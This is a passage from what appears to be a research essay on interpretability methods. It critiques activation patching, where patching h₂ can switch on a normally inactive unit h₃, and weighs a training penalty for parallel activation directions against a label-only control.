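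The patch used the variation in h₂ to switch on h₃, which is never active on normal inputs, so its effect doesn't show that the direction carries x. Jiang cites earlier work that found that this happens in practice. One check is to patch h₂ and h₃ together as a two-dimensional subspace. Each then takes the value it has for the other input, so h₃ stays at zero and the output doesn't change. If an effect disappears when the subspace grows, the smaller patch probably created it.

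Changing the arrangement of the activations during training tests geometry more directly. Zeng and Wang trained models with a penalty for non-parallel arrows, without training them to predict the answers. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%. The penalty worked best in the higher layers, where it raised accuracy on the first test of inference by 21 percentage points. In the lower layers, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant.

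This result supports the idea that parallel directions help the models, but the penalty also gave them information about the true context and correct response for every trial, which it used to group the activations. A control could use the same labels to push the conditions apart without requiring parallel directions. If the control helped equally well, the benefit would come from the labels rather than the geometry.
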